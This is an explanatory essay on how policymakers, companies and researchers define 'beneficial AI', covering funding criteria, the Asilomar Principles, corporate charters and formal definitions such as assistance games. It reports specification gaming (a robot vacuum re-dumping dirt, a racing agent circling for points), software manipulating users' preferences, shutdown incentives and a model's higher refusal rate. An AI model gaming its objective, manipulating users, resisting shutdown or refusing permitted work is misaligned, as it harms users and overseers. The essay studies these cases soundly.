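# How "beneficial AI" is defined and disputed among policymakers and machine learning researchers

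## What "beneficial AI" can mean

"Beneficial AI" is artificial intelligence that somebody judges to do good. Since the mid-2010s, researchers, companies and governments have used the phrase, or similar ones such as "AI for good", to describe what they want from the technology. Hardly anyone opposes beneficial AI, but disagreements start when people define it. They often don't, because the phrase makes sense without specifying who benefits, how much, or who judges the benefit.

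Many definitions of "beneficial AI" come from machine learning researchers and policymakers. Machine learning researchers build systems that learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. They work at universities and companies and publish mostly at large annual conferences. Policymakers are the legislators, ministers, civil servants and officials of funding agencies and international bodies who fund AI, buy it or write rules for it.

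Researchers and policymakers both need the word "beneficial" to justify what they do. A researcher who applies for public money has to say how the public will benefit. The University of Utah's *NSF Merit Review Criteria & Funding Priorities* explains that reviewers at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) weigh each proposal on its intellectual merit and its "broader impacts", meaning how the research benefits society. A minister who spends public money on AI has to show taxpayers a return, and a legislator who wants to restrict AI has to say what good the restriction protects.

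The label "beneficial" matters most when the people an AI project is meant to help do not pay for it. Berendt (2018), in *AI for the Common Good?!*, observed that this is generally true of "AI for Social Good" projects, whose intended beneficiaries do not pay for them directly. A company that sells translation software can cite its sales as evidence of the software's value, but these projects have no market price to show what they are worth, so the label "social good" has to stand in for one.

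### Four questions and an invented case

Any claim that an AI system is beneficial assumes answers to four questions, even if the speaker doesn't notice: beneficial compared with what, for whom, by what measure, and in whose judgement? Berendt put a related set to AI researchers, asking what the problem is, who defines it, what role knowledge plays and which side effects matter. Berendt's questions are suited to planning a project, and the four above to assessing a finished claim.

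In a hypothetical example, a health service treats 900 patients in a city and 100 in rural areas, and its doctors diagnose 80% of them correctly in both places. The service can either buy an AI diagnostic tool that works better on city patients than on rural ones, or spend the same money on nurses.

| Option | City: correct out of 900 | Country: correct out of 100 | All 1,000 patients | Total if each country diagnosis counts three times |
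|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's care | 720 (80%) | 80 (80%) | 800 (80%) | 960 |
| Diagnostic tool | 828 (92%) | 72 (72%) | 900 (90%) | 1,044 |
| More nurses | 792 (88%) | 88 (88%) | 880 (88%) | 1,056 |

If every correct diagnosis counts equally, the tool beats today's care by 100 and the nurses by 20. But suppose the health service counts each correct rural diagnosis three times, because a missed illness does more damage where the nearest hospital is hours away. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists a principle of this kind among the reasonable candidates for guiding AI. It adds up everyone's interests and gives extra weight to those of the worst-off. With the rural weighting, the result depends on what the tool is compared with, because it beats today's care by 84 but loses to the nurses by 12.

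This result doesn't depend on a weight of exactly three. Compared with the nurses, the tool gains 36 correct diagnoses in the city and loses 16 in the country, so it does worse if a country diagnosis counts for more than 2.25 (36/16) city ones. Compared with today's care, it gains 108 and loses 8, so it does worse only if a country diagnosis counts for more than 13.5 city ones. At any weight between 2.25 and 13.5, the tool is better than today's care but a worse choice than the nurses.

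In practice, the table may never include the nurses. Ben Green argues in *Data Science as Political Action* (2018) that efforts to promote social good with data tend to assume that gradual, technology-centred reform is the right strategy. Someone who makes that assumption will compare the tool with today's care or with another tool.

Asking "for whom" gives a simpler split between city patients, who get 108 more correct diagnoses, and country patients, who get 8 fewer. The same purchase benefits one group and harms the other. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, retells a real case of this kind from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that let large farms harvest tomatoes quickly and cheaply, and an estimated 32,000 jobs in the tomato industry disappeared. An organisation representing farm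 workers sued university officials for spending tax money on a machine that, it said, benefited a handful of private interests at the expense of farmworkers, small farmers and consumers. Many people saw the machine's opponents as enemies of progress, and Winner thought this kept their losses from getting a proper hearing.

Berendt compared several sets of AI principles and found that they name different beneficiaries, from "all people" to "as many people as possible", and do not specify how to share the gains. In the invented case, "as many people as possible" could favor either option. The tool is better if the phrase refers to extra correct diagnoses (100 versus 80), while the nurses are better if it refers to people living in a place where care improves (1,000 versus 900).

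The result also depends on the measure, even if the comparison is always with today's care and all 1,000 patients count equally. The average rises by ten points, but the rate in the worse-served place falls by eight, and the gap between city and country grows from zero to twenty points. A health service that reports the average could call this a success, even though it would break a promise of equal care.

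All three figures also measure benefit by correct diagnoses, though patients presumably want to get well. Asking patients what they want is also unreliable, because, as Gabriel points out, preferences adapt to circumstances, and people who have had little may come to want less than they are due. Rural patients who have had poor care for years might therefore report that they are satisfied with the tool. Whether that satisfaction counts as benefit depends on whether benefit is measured by what people say they want or by what is good for them.

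Even when the facts are the same, whether the tool counts as beneficial also depends on who decides and by what rule. If the patients vote between the tool and today's care, each considering only their own chances, the tool wins by 900 votes to 100. If each of the two places can veto any change, the tool fails but the nurses pass, because both places gain from them. Most health services use neither rule, and an official with a budget decides.

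Berendt applies to AI a distinction from political philosophy between substantive and proceduralist accounts of the common good. A substantive account lists the things that are good, such as health or liberty, while a proceduralist account says how people should work out together what is good. Berendt finds purely substantive accounts problematic, partly because twentieth-century authoritarian regimes also claimed to serve a common good. Gabriel likewise sees the main difficulty as finding fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, more than discovering the true moral theory and programming it into AI. Relying on a procedure does not fully avoid the problem, because someone still has to choose which procedure to use, such as one vote per patient or one veto per place.

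### Beneficial, safe, aligned, ethical and profitable

Several neighbouring words often stand in for "beneficial", and each leaves something out.

A system is safe if it is unlikely to cause serious harm, even if it does no good. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers give the extreme case. If nobody ever built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities, it would cause no harm, but the world would also miss out on what they expect to be massive benefits.

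An aligned system acts on the intentions or values of some person or group, so a system aligned with a fraudster does not benefit other people. Gabriel distinguishes six things a system could align with: instructions, expressed intentions, preferences revealed by behaviour, the preferences a person would have if rational and informed, the person's interests, and moral values. Only the last two come close to "beneficial". Gabriel adds that a system could be safe and reliable but still fall far short of what is best.

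An ethical system respects rights and duties as well as producing good results, and these aims can conflict. Gabriel's example is that it could be wrong to scapegoat an innocent person to prevent violence, even if the whole society would gain.

A profitable system earns money for its owners. The law in Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, distinguishes that from public benefit. The Delaware Code provides for "public benefit corporations", whose managers must balance the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its founding certificate. The code defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on at least one category of people, communities or interests other than stockholders as such. The maker of the invented tool could satisfy that definition by naming city patients.

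### Definitions that nobody states

Some later work tries to define benefit exactly, sometimes mathematically, but this is rare. A definition usually becomes established through rules and habits that reward some kinds of work over others, and the people who follow them don't have to write it down.

Funding criteria are the most visible case. In December 2025 the National Science Board (2025), which sets policy for the NSF, recommended that the agency pursue renaming its "Broader Impacts" criterion "Societal Benefits". The board's report also repeats an earlier position that everything the NSF funds must benefit the American people, so the intended beneficiaries are one nation's people. *NSF Unveils Reorganization and Updates to Merit Review Criteria*, a summary from the American Educational Research Association (AERA), includes economic competitiveness and national security among the societal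 benefits. Neither was new to applicants, since the Utah guide already lists both as outcomes a proposal can aim at, along with public engagement and societal well-being. An applicant can therefore satisfy the criterion with a project that strengthens an industry or the military, without having to argue that this is what "benefit" means.

Peer review influences researchers in a similar way. NeurIPS (2026), one of the most prestigious machine learning conferences, asks reviewers to judge a paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality. For an ordinary submission, reviewers assess significance first by whether the results are "impactful for the community". The guidelines refer to researchers and practitioners who might use or build on the work, but don't mention patients. For a separate category of papers that start from a real application, the organisers want new methods compared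 with the non-machine-learning approaches in common use. A paper on the invented tool would have to make that comparison only if its authors chose this category. Even then, the natural comparison would be with current diagnostic practice, and the paper could still leave out the nurses.

Authors write with these reviewers in mind, which influences the values their papers "uplift". The term comes from *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022), which records the values uplifted in influential papers. It defines a value as a property that people consider desirable in a certain kind of thing, as speed is in an antelope. A paper uplifts a value when it presents that property as desirable. If the abstract for the diagnostic tool said the tool was more accurate than every earlier system, it would uplift performance. Its authors could include that claim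 just because they expect reviewers to like it, without believing that patients care most about average accuracy.

Benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare systems by score, turn such preferences into numbers. If the usual benchmark for diagnostic tools reported only the average, the invented tool would score 90 against 80 and the country patients' losses would not show. Later tools would then compete on the same average. According to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), heavy emphasis on performance measures pushes later research further towards performance at the expense of more varied aims, and the values behind a model often go unstated during peer review and after publication.

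Researchers who set out to measure benefit end up defining it by their choice of tests. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI asked separately whether their training made a language model more aligned and whether it made it more beneficial. They drew up fifteen "beneficial traits", including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, from recurring concerns in alignment research, and rewarded a model for showing them in conversations about subjects such as health, law and business. They measured benefit with ten tests of health and mental-health answers, and the trained model beat the comparison model on nine.

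The researchers compared the new model with another version trained with the same amount of computing power but without the special rewards; no clinic or nurse took part. They measured the quality of answers, in some tests against criteria that physicians had written, but not anyone's health afterwards. They also chose the tests and the fifteen traits the model learned. One side effect shows how much that choice can matter. In everyday conversations, the new model refused requests 2.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the other version, and a cautious company and a frustrated user could reasonably disagree about whether that is an improvement. Jagadeesh and colleagues do not present their list of traits as complete or canonical, and they write that societal deliberation and democratic input should inform the choice of values for advanced AI.

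Official wording can also settle a definition, mostly through repetition. Leach studied six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. At the first, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was working on tools that might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that its current systems could not yet do so. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without that caveat. Leach sees a pattern in which senators repeated the industry's claims without the qualifications and treated the benefits as a good for everyone, without asking whether a small group might collect most of them. The evidence is a set of representative quotations, some of which fit the pattern less well than others. Senator Dick Durbin, for example, spoke only of AI's "potential" and of what drug companies "could" do with it.

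Scholars in science and technology studies, the social science of how scientific work and society shape each other, call the larger visions behind such talk "sociotechnical imaginaries". These are shared, publicly promoted visions of a desirable future that a technology is expected to bring. Jasanoff and Kim (2009) introduced the concept in *Containing the Atom*, which compares nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. In the United States, the state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might run away and needed "containment". In South Korea, the dominant vision was "atoms for development", which treated nuclear power as national progress. The two countries responded very differently to shocks such as the accident at Three Mile Island, and Jasanoff and Kim trace the difference to these visions.

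Jasanoff and Kim wrote about nations, but in 2015 Jasanoff redefined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne explain in *Shaping the future* (2025) that this change opened the concept to companies, social movements and professional societies. In *A Qualitative Study on Cultural Hegemony and the Impacts of AI*, Brown, Larasati and colleagues (2024) used it to examine how AI researchers and developers talk about the effects of their work. They assumed, but did not test, that the future powerful people imagine as desirable will determine AI's impact. That assumption is still a reason to look closely at what the field's leading researchers and companies said they wanted.

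## How AI researchers and companies adopted the goal, from 2014

Before "beneficial AI" caught on, a small group of people who worried about machines far more capable than humans used the phrase "friendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, coined it in the early 2000s as a technical term for a hypothetical AI that would reliably act on human values. He wanted designers to build in friendliness from the start, while accepting that their designs might have flaws and that the machine would keep learning.

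Yudkowsky also proposed a way to settle whose judgement counts. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to who they wish they were, and would act where people would want the same thing. This defines benefit by an imaginary procedure, so nobody can run it and check the result.

The word "beneficial" was broad enough to describe a translation program as well as a superintelligence (an AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything), so even researchers who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could use it. This breadth mattered in 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk warned publicly that advanced AI could end the human race, and some AI researchers felt that one-sided coverage was damaging their field's reputation.

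### The 2015 letter and its research agenda

The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In early January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico and circulated an open letter among the guests. Tegmark wanted a text that people worried about AI and people sceptical of those worries could both sign. The letter, which FLI published on 12 January, said AI might help eradicate disease and poverty, and called for research on how to gain such benefits while avoiding "pitfalls". More than 150 people signed at first, and the total later passed 8,000.

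*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) set out the agenda behind the letter. The three had drafted the agenda with input from people at the conference. They wrote that AI research had until then focused largely on techniques that were neutral about purpose. They wanted AI that is "beneficial to society" and also "robust in the sense that the benefits are guaranteed", and explained that this guarantee requires AI systems to do what "we" want.

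This defines "robust" but leaves "beneficial" open, and it blurs the difference between an aligned system and a beneficial one.

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. For an AI system, such a proof would have the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". In the technical part of the agenda, Russell and colleagues describe two ways a system with a valid proof could still fail to be beneficial. The assumptions φ may be false in the real world, or ψ may be the wrong thing to require.

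Russell and colleagues use the example of a robot vacuum cleaner to show how a system can meet its formal requirement and still behave badly. If the robot is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. It meets the requirement, but the floor stays dirty. A better requirement would refer to the cleanliness of the floor, but no proof can show that this one is right either, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against. Russell and colleagues therefore say that people have to decide what "good behaviour" means in each area of use, although Russell later attempted a general definition based on human preferences.

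The agenda does cover the people who might lose. Its topics for later research include which jobs will disappear and when, whether the resulting inequality will fall along lines of race, class and gender, and whether GDP per head would still be a suitable measure in a heavily automated economy. These topics include both "for whom" and "by what measure", but a signatory could support the research without taking a position on any of the answers.

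Even without a definition, the wording affected how FLI spent its money. Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants in January 2015. Almost three years later, *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Conn, 2017) announced another FLI grant round in nearly the same words as the agenda, except that the benefits now had to be only "somewhat guaranteed".

### How the Asilomar Principles came about

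FLI held its second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) lists more than 150 participants. Many were prominent AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell. Many came from companies, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, and Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google. Economists, philosophers, a few UN officials, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union and a director from Human Rights Watch also attended. Musk and Tallinn both spoke at the conference and were among its sponsors.

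The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the organisers' attempt to find out what vision, if any, the AI community shared. They compiled a long list of views on how to manage AI, starting from published reports on its opportunities and threats. They then merged overlapping items into draft principles, surveyed attendees before the Asilomar conference and revised the draft heavily in response.

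At Asilomar, small groups worked on the draft, adding several principles, improving others and sometimes producing competing versions of the same one. FLI then surveyed all the attendees on every version. The final list has 23 principles, and FLI says at least 90% of participants supported each one.

The institute's account omits the principles that fell short and the versions that lost, which would show where the attendees disagreed. If everyone on the list voted, 16 people were enough to block a principle. A threshold that high favours wording that people can accept for different reasons. Under Principle 14, for instance, AI should benefit "as many people as possible", a phrase that could justify either the diagnostic tool or the nurses in the invented health service. A principle that put the worst-off first would have been more useful to the health service but would presumably have met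 more opposition.

*Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), an attendee's account, describes a less orderly discussion than the official version does. It calls most of the proposed principles "generic platitudes" and compares the debate over them to the hallucinations people have in a sensory deprivation tank. Reactions at the lunch session ranged from eye-rolling to strong emotion. A Harvard philosophy professor led the attendee's table to an answer that seemed obviously correct in hindsight, while the attendee heard that people at other tables nearly came to blows. How well participants had thought about a principle before voting on it seems to have depended partly on which table they were at.

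Slate Star Codex found the Asilomar conference more successful at making research on AI safety respectable. In one well-received talk, a speaker described a postdoc who had hidden an interest in the subject from a professor, then learned that the professor was secretly working on it too. Eminent researchers heard other eminent people call for an end to this taboo, and heard the audience applaud. The blog concludes that the event created common knowledge of an agreement, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

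Soon after publication, the technology site Gizmodo reported that the principles had nearly 2,300 endorsements, 880 of them from AI and robotics researchers. The total later passed 5,700. A resolution introduced in California's legislature in 2023, available on the bill-tracking site LegiScan, reproduces the principles in full.

### "Beneficial" against "undirected"

Principle 1 is that AI researchers should aim for "beneficial intelligence" instead of "undirected intelligence". Conn interviewed several researchers about it in 2017, and they all agreed with the general idea, but their reasons were not very consistent with each other.

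Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, had signed the principles but doubted that "beneficial" had a clear meaning. In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), Lin pointed out that it is rarely possible to benefit everybody, and that maximising benefit usually means acting against some group's interests. Anyone who accepts this trade-off has adopted consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results, perhaps without noticing. Lin thought this way of thinking came naturally to engineers, who are used to weighing numbers. But a consequentialist might approve of severely harming a few people if it made the larger community happier overall, and rights exist partly to rule that out. Lin had the same worry about Principle 14.

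John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, liked the word "beneficial" for almost the same reason that Lin distrusted it. Havens told Conn that people tend to assume anything intelligent is good, whereas "beneficial" makes them say who benefits and what they are putting first. It may not do so in practice, since the principles were published without answering either question and thousands of people still signed them.

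People also interpreted "undirected" differently. The AI researcher Susan Craw found the word odd and would have put the beneficial part first. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, read it technically. He argued that very few possible intelligent agents have goals that suit humanity, so a developer who doesn't aim for one of them will almost certainly build something else. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene read it as a point about responsibility, arguing that toolmakers who say someone else decides how to use their tools let power flow to people who already have it. A researcher could address Yampolskiy's concern about the machine's goals while ignoring Greene's about its makers' conduct, or the reverse.

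Blue and Hogan (2024) later noted in *Getting democracy wrong* that the principle also has a logical problem. It treats "undirected" and "beneficial" as opposites, but an undirected system could turn out to be beneficial, and a carefully directed one, such as an autonomous weapon, could be harmful.

Signing did not always mean full agreement. The computer scientist Dan Weld signed, and agreed with the principle that warns against assuming any upper limit on future AI. But he told the institute that the principle seemed to imply superhuman AI was close, and that this impression could distract from nearer problems such as job losses.

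Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, was happy with the vagueness. "We hope people will interpret it in many ways," he told Gizmodo. He wanted developers to think about the consequences of their tools as well as make them stronger and faster. That is a reasonable aim for a first statement, but it leaves a principle that can't be used to judge anything, since nearly every developer can describe some benefit. Lin told Gizmodo that people at Asilomar had talked a lot about aligning AI with human values and little about what those values are.

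### The objection to an invited group

Blue and Hogan object to the process more than to the wording. They compare it with an earlier conference at Asilomar, in 1975, where some 140 scientists and a few lawyers and journalists discussed the dangers of combining DNA from different organisms. The scientists had paused some of their own experiments, and they worked out safety conditions for resuming them. Admirers regard this as a model of responsible science. Critics reply that the people who wanted to do the research also decided which questions to ask about it, and that they treated it as a problem of laboratory safety, leaving out whether the public wanted the technology and who would own it.

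Some organisers of the 1975 conference came to doubt its model. Several attended a follow-up meeting in 2000, which concluded that the original format no longer suited new technologies because opinion had become polarised and commercial interests too strong. Paul Berg, who led the 1975 effort, wrote in 2008 that such self-governance would come too late once company scientists dominated a field. By that standard, the model was poorly suited to AI in 2017. Blue and Hogan argue that FLI let the public read the principles but not shape the agenda, and that well-known critics of AI's present harms, such as Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble, were missing.

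Some of their details are wrong. They put the attendance at over 1,000, several times the number on FLI's list, and they count Meredith Whittaker among the absent critics, although Conn names Whittaker in the caption of the group photograph. They also say that the conference concentrated on existential risk, but its programme had sessions on jobs, law and ethics as well as an afternoon on superintelligence. These errors don't weaken the main objection, that the group that defined the goal was too narrow. A smaller meeting makes that group narrower still, and a sympathetic first-hand account on Slate Star Codex noted that most attendees were American or European and that they lacked comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers.

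In 2017, Aguirre told Gizmodo that the organisers hoped to involve "a very diverse set of stakeholders" while basing the process on the knowledge of developers, who understand what the systems can do and where they may be going. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) presents the principles as aspirational goals and as material for "vigorous discussion", and the institute later published interviews and articles about them.

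The argument from expertise works for some of the principles, since developers probably know more than most people about whether a system can explain its decisions. It works less well for the question of who should gain from AI, where developers have no special knowledge and may have a financial interest. The later discussion could have made up for this if it had led to changes, but Gizmodo noted that the principles came with no provision for updating or enforcing them.

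Outsiders did propose changes. Within weeks, in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) complained that the two transparency principles, which covered explanations of harm and of AI's part in court decisions, were much too narrow. Hibbard expected advanced systems to act in ways too complex and subtle for people to perceive, and wanted openness about the systems' purposes and how they pursue them. Without this openness, the public would have trouble judging whether a system was beneficial by any definition.

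### Rules, incentives and motives

Even if researchers agree on a beneficial design, someone still has to get developers to choose it. Seth Baum, who directs a think tank on global catastrophes, addressed this problem in a 2017 paper, with some funding from FLI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *On the Promotion of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* summarises the argument.

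Baum distinguishes extrinsic measures, which outsiders impose on developers, from intrinsic measures, which make developers want to do beneficial work. Extrinsic measures can be constraints, such as bans on dangerous designs, or incentives, such as grants for safe ones. Intrinsic measures include building social norms among researchers, choosing messengers they respect, framing the message to appeal to them and stigmatizing harmful work.

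Most earlier proposals were extrinsic, and Baum thought this a mistake because extrinsic measures depend on how people react to them. Laws that make owners clean up after their dogs work well with hardly any enforcement, since most people accept the norm. A constitutional ban on burning the American flag, however, might lead to more burning in protest. Penalties are also inadequate where AI could cause a catastrophe, because no fine could make up for the damage, and in the worst case nobody would survive to collect it. Baum also warned campaigners not to portray AI researchers as people who don't care about the public, since that could alienate the researchers, whom the campaigners need.

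The evidence for this comes mostly from other fields, such as environmental protection, and Baum ran no experiment on AI researchers. Still, Asilomar fits the description of an intrinsic measure quite closely, because respected people delivered the message and challenged a taboo. The conference also shows a limit of the scheme, which is that researchers who sincerely want to do beneficial work can all feel that they are succeeding even if each has a different idea of what is beneficial.

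### From mission statements to company law

OpenAI adopted the language in December 2015, eleven months after the open letter. Altman, Musk and others announced it as a non-profit laboratory that would advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". They said non-profit status would let researchers concentrate on doing good without having to make money for investors.

The charter that OpenAI published in April 2018 was more specific. It said OpenAI's mission was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and it defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project had compatible values and a concern for safety, and came close to building AGI first. This promise is unusual for a laboratory because it commits OpenAI to giving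 something up. The charter did not define the benefit, however, and "all of humanity" is an even harder standard to meet than "as many people as possible", so Lin's remark that one can rarely benefit everybody applies directly to it.

OpenAI changed its legal form when it needed more money than donors would give. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company under the non-profit's control and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. In October 2025 it replaced that company with a public benefit corporation whose shares have no such cap. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the corporation and kept the power to appoint its directors.

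The mission statement in the non-profit's tax returns also changed. In the 2023 return, it referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 version omitted "safely" and the clause about financial return, leaving only the aim that AGI should benefit all of humanity. The removal of "safely" is weak evidence that the non-profit's views had changed, since the 2018 charter had already stated the mission in almost the same words as the 2024 return. The removal of the financial clause is more informative, because a company with ordinary shareholders could hardly keep claiming that it didn't need to generate returns.

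OpenAI's directors now have the balancing duty that Delaware places on public benefit corporations, but the law gives them little guidance on how to carry it out. Directors meet the duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so bad that no person of sound judgement would approve it. At least every two years, the company must report to its stockholders on how it has promoted its public benefit, but it doesn't have to publish the report unless its own rules require that. Only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so a member of the public who thinks OpenAI has failed humanity cannot.

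Before OpenAI's 2025 restructuring went through, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a commitment that its directors would consider only the mission, not investors' returns, on questions of safety and security. The directors can still weigh the mission against returns on everything else, including who receives the benefits and at what price.

Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, was a public benefit corporation from early on. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", which is no more exact than OpenAI's and does not specify who judges the benefit. In 2023 the company described an extra safeguard, a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which gives part of that job to trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and would gradually gain the power to elect most of its board.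 But the trustees choose their own successors, and under the 2023 rules a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

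## Attempts at an exact definition, from 2016

The Asilomar Principles and the company charters left "beneficial" undefined, so nobody could check whether a particular system qualified. From 2016, a few researchers proposed criteria that would allow this check, at least in principle. Their definitions differ mainly in whether they are based on what people want, how well people's lives go, or what people are able to do.

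### What people want

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped write the 2015 research agenda, adapts the usual definition of machine intelligence, in which a machine is intelligent if we can expect its actions to achieve its own objectives. He calls a machine beneficial to the extent that its actions "can be expected to achieve our objectives".

This definition avoids having to list what is good. ITU's *Is ‘provably beneficial’ AI possible?* reports Russell's view that nobody knows how to specify the "good" in "AI for good" as a fixed objective. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell explains that "objectives" means people's preferences among complete futures, including gambles between them, so the term can cover anything a person cares about.

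These preferences are in people's heads, so the machine has to work them out. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives three principles for this. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, r(s, h, a; θ), where s is the state of the world, h and a are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ; θ), the total reward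 over time, where γ makes later rewards count for less.

In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human puts weight θ on paperclips and 1 − θ on staples. The human goes first and makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the human makes two staples, the robot might estimate θ at 1/6 and make 90 staples, which it expects to be worth 75, against 50 for the mixed batch. If the human makes one of each, the robot's estimate is 1/2, and it expects the mixed batch to be worth 50, against 45 for 90 of either kind.

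If θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples, someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot would respond to two staples by making 90 staples, for a total of 46.9, and to one of each by making the mixed batch, for a total of 51. The human therefore does better by giving up a little reward to teach the robot.

Russell also reports that, under certain assumptions about its initial beliefs, a robot that solves an assistance game is on average no worse for the human than having no robot. If such a robot is uncertain what people want, he reports, it has no incentive to stop them from switching it off.

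The basic game assumes one human whose θ never changes, and the main objections concern people who don't fit that description. Some have adapted to having little, as the first section described. Russell addresses a related problem, that people act irrationally, by saying the machine must model how they actually think. Otherwise it would infer that someone who loses at chess wanted to lose. Such a model helps the machine account for mistakes, but if someone really has come to want less, improving the model will only produce a more accurate estimate of that reduced preference.

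A machine could also score well by changing what people want. Russell gives the example of social media software that maximises clicks and thereby learns to make users more predictable. He describes preventing such manipulation as an open problem, along with deciding whether a machine should serve a person as they were in 2022 or as they have become by 2035.

The hardest word in the definition is "our", because when preferences conflict, somebody has to decide how much weight to give to cruel people, to people who mainly want more than their neighbours, and to people who want something very strongly. Researchers have built assistance games with several humans, but Russell still lists how to weigh their preferences among the unsolved problems. So the definition is fairly precise for one person with stable wishes, but much less so for a health service or a country.

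### How well people's lives go

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe, then at OpenAI, wrote a series of blog posts on what he called "AI Benefits". He limited the term to uses of AI that are good for humanity and that profit-seeking businesses would not provide anyway. For example, companies may neglect a product that helps slow climate change because they can't charge everyone who gains from it. They may also neglect one that would greatly improve the lives of people too poor to pay much for it.

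O'Keefe's comparison amounts to wellbeing with a project minus wellbeing without it, though he gives no equation. By this standard, a drug that a company would have developed anyway is good for patients but isn't an AI Benefit. After a reader pointed out that markets might produce most of the good that AI does, O'Keefe clarified that he was describing only the part he wanted to study.

*AI Benefits Post 2* makes wellbeing the main goal and adds fair distribution, people's autonomy, democratic decision-making and caution about predicting effects on complex systems. It also uses Gabriel's six senses of alignment to argue that an aligned system is not necessarily beneficial.

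| What the system follows | An objection from Gabriel | Beneficial by definition, according to O'Keefe? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | An agent told to maximise its score in a racing game went round in circles and never finished the race | No, one person's wishes |
| Expressed intentions | People can intend something harmful or mistaken | No, one person's wishes |
| Revealed preferences | People choose things that harm them, or want to harm others | No, one person's wishes |
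| Informed preferences | A rational and well-informed person can still want to do harm | No, one person's wishes |
| Interests | Stealing may be in someone's interest | No, one person's good |
| Moral values | People disagree about which values to use and who should choose them | Yes |

The fraudster's system from the first section supports the first five rows, but the last row is less certain. Gabriel's full wording is that the system does what it morally ought to do "as defined by the individual or society", and O'Keefe's quotation omits the quoted words. Under the full wording, a system could be aligned with the values of a cruel society and benefit hardly anyone. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) also criticises Gabriel's account of values as too vague to put into practice. It proposes defining values as the criteria people use when making choices, excluding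 criteria that are only a means to something else.

O'Keefe's own definition has a gap too, since it has several goals and no rule for trading them off. He writes that he has not come close to solving this. In a discussion below the post, he liked the idea of maximising years of healthy life but was uncomfortable with a very powerful organisation imposing that goal on the world. Wellbeing therefore comes first only until it conflicts seriously enough with democracy, and he does not say how serious the conflict must be.

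### What people are able to do

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, build on the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who assess people's lives by what they are actually able to do and be. A library book is useless to someone who can't read or can't get to the library. London and Heidari therefore treat each possible way of living as the result of a person's resources, their own characteristics and the society around them. They then define three sets:

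- **Freedom** contains every way of living open to the person.
- **Real freedom** contains only those that keep the person above a minimum level of basic capabilities, such as health, thought and control over their surroundings.
- **Maximal life plans** are the available ways of living that no other available one beats by the person's own considered values. One beats another only if it is at least as good for all of the person's goals and better for at least one, so a life centred on work and a life centred on family can both belong to this set.

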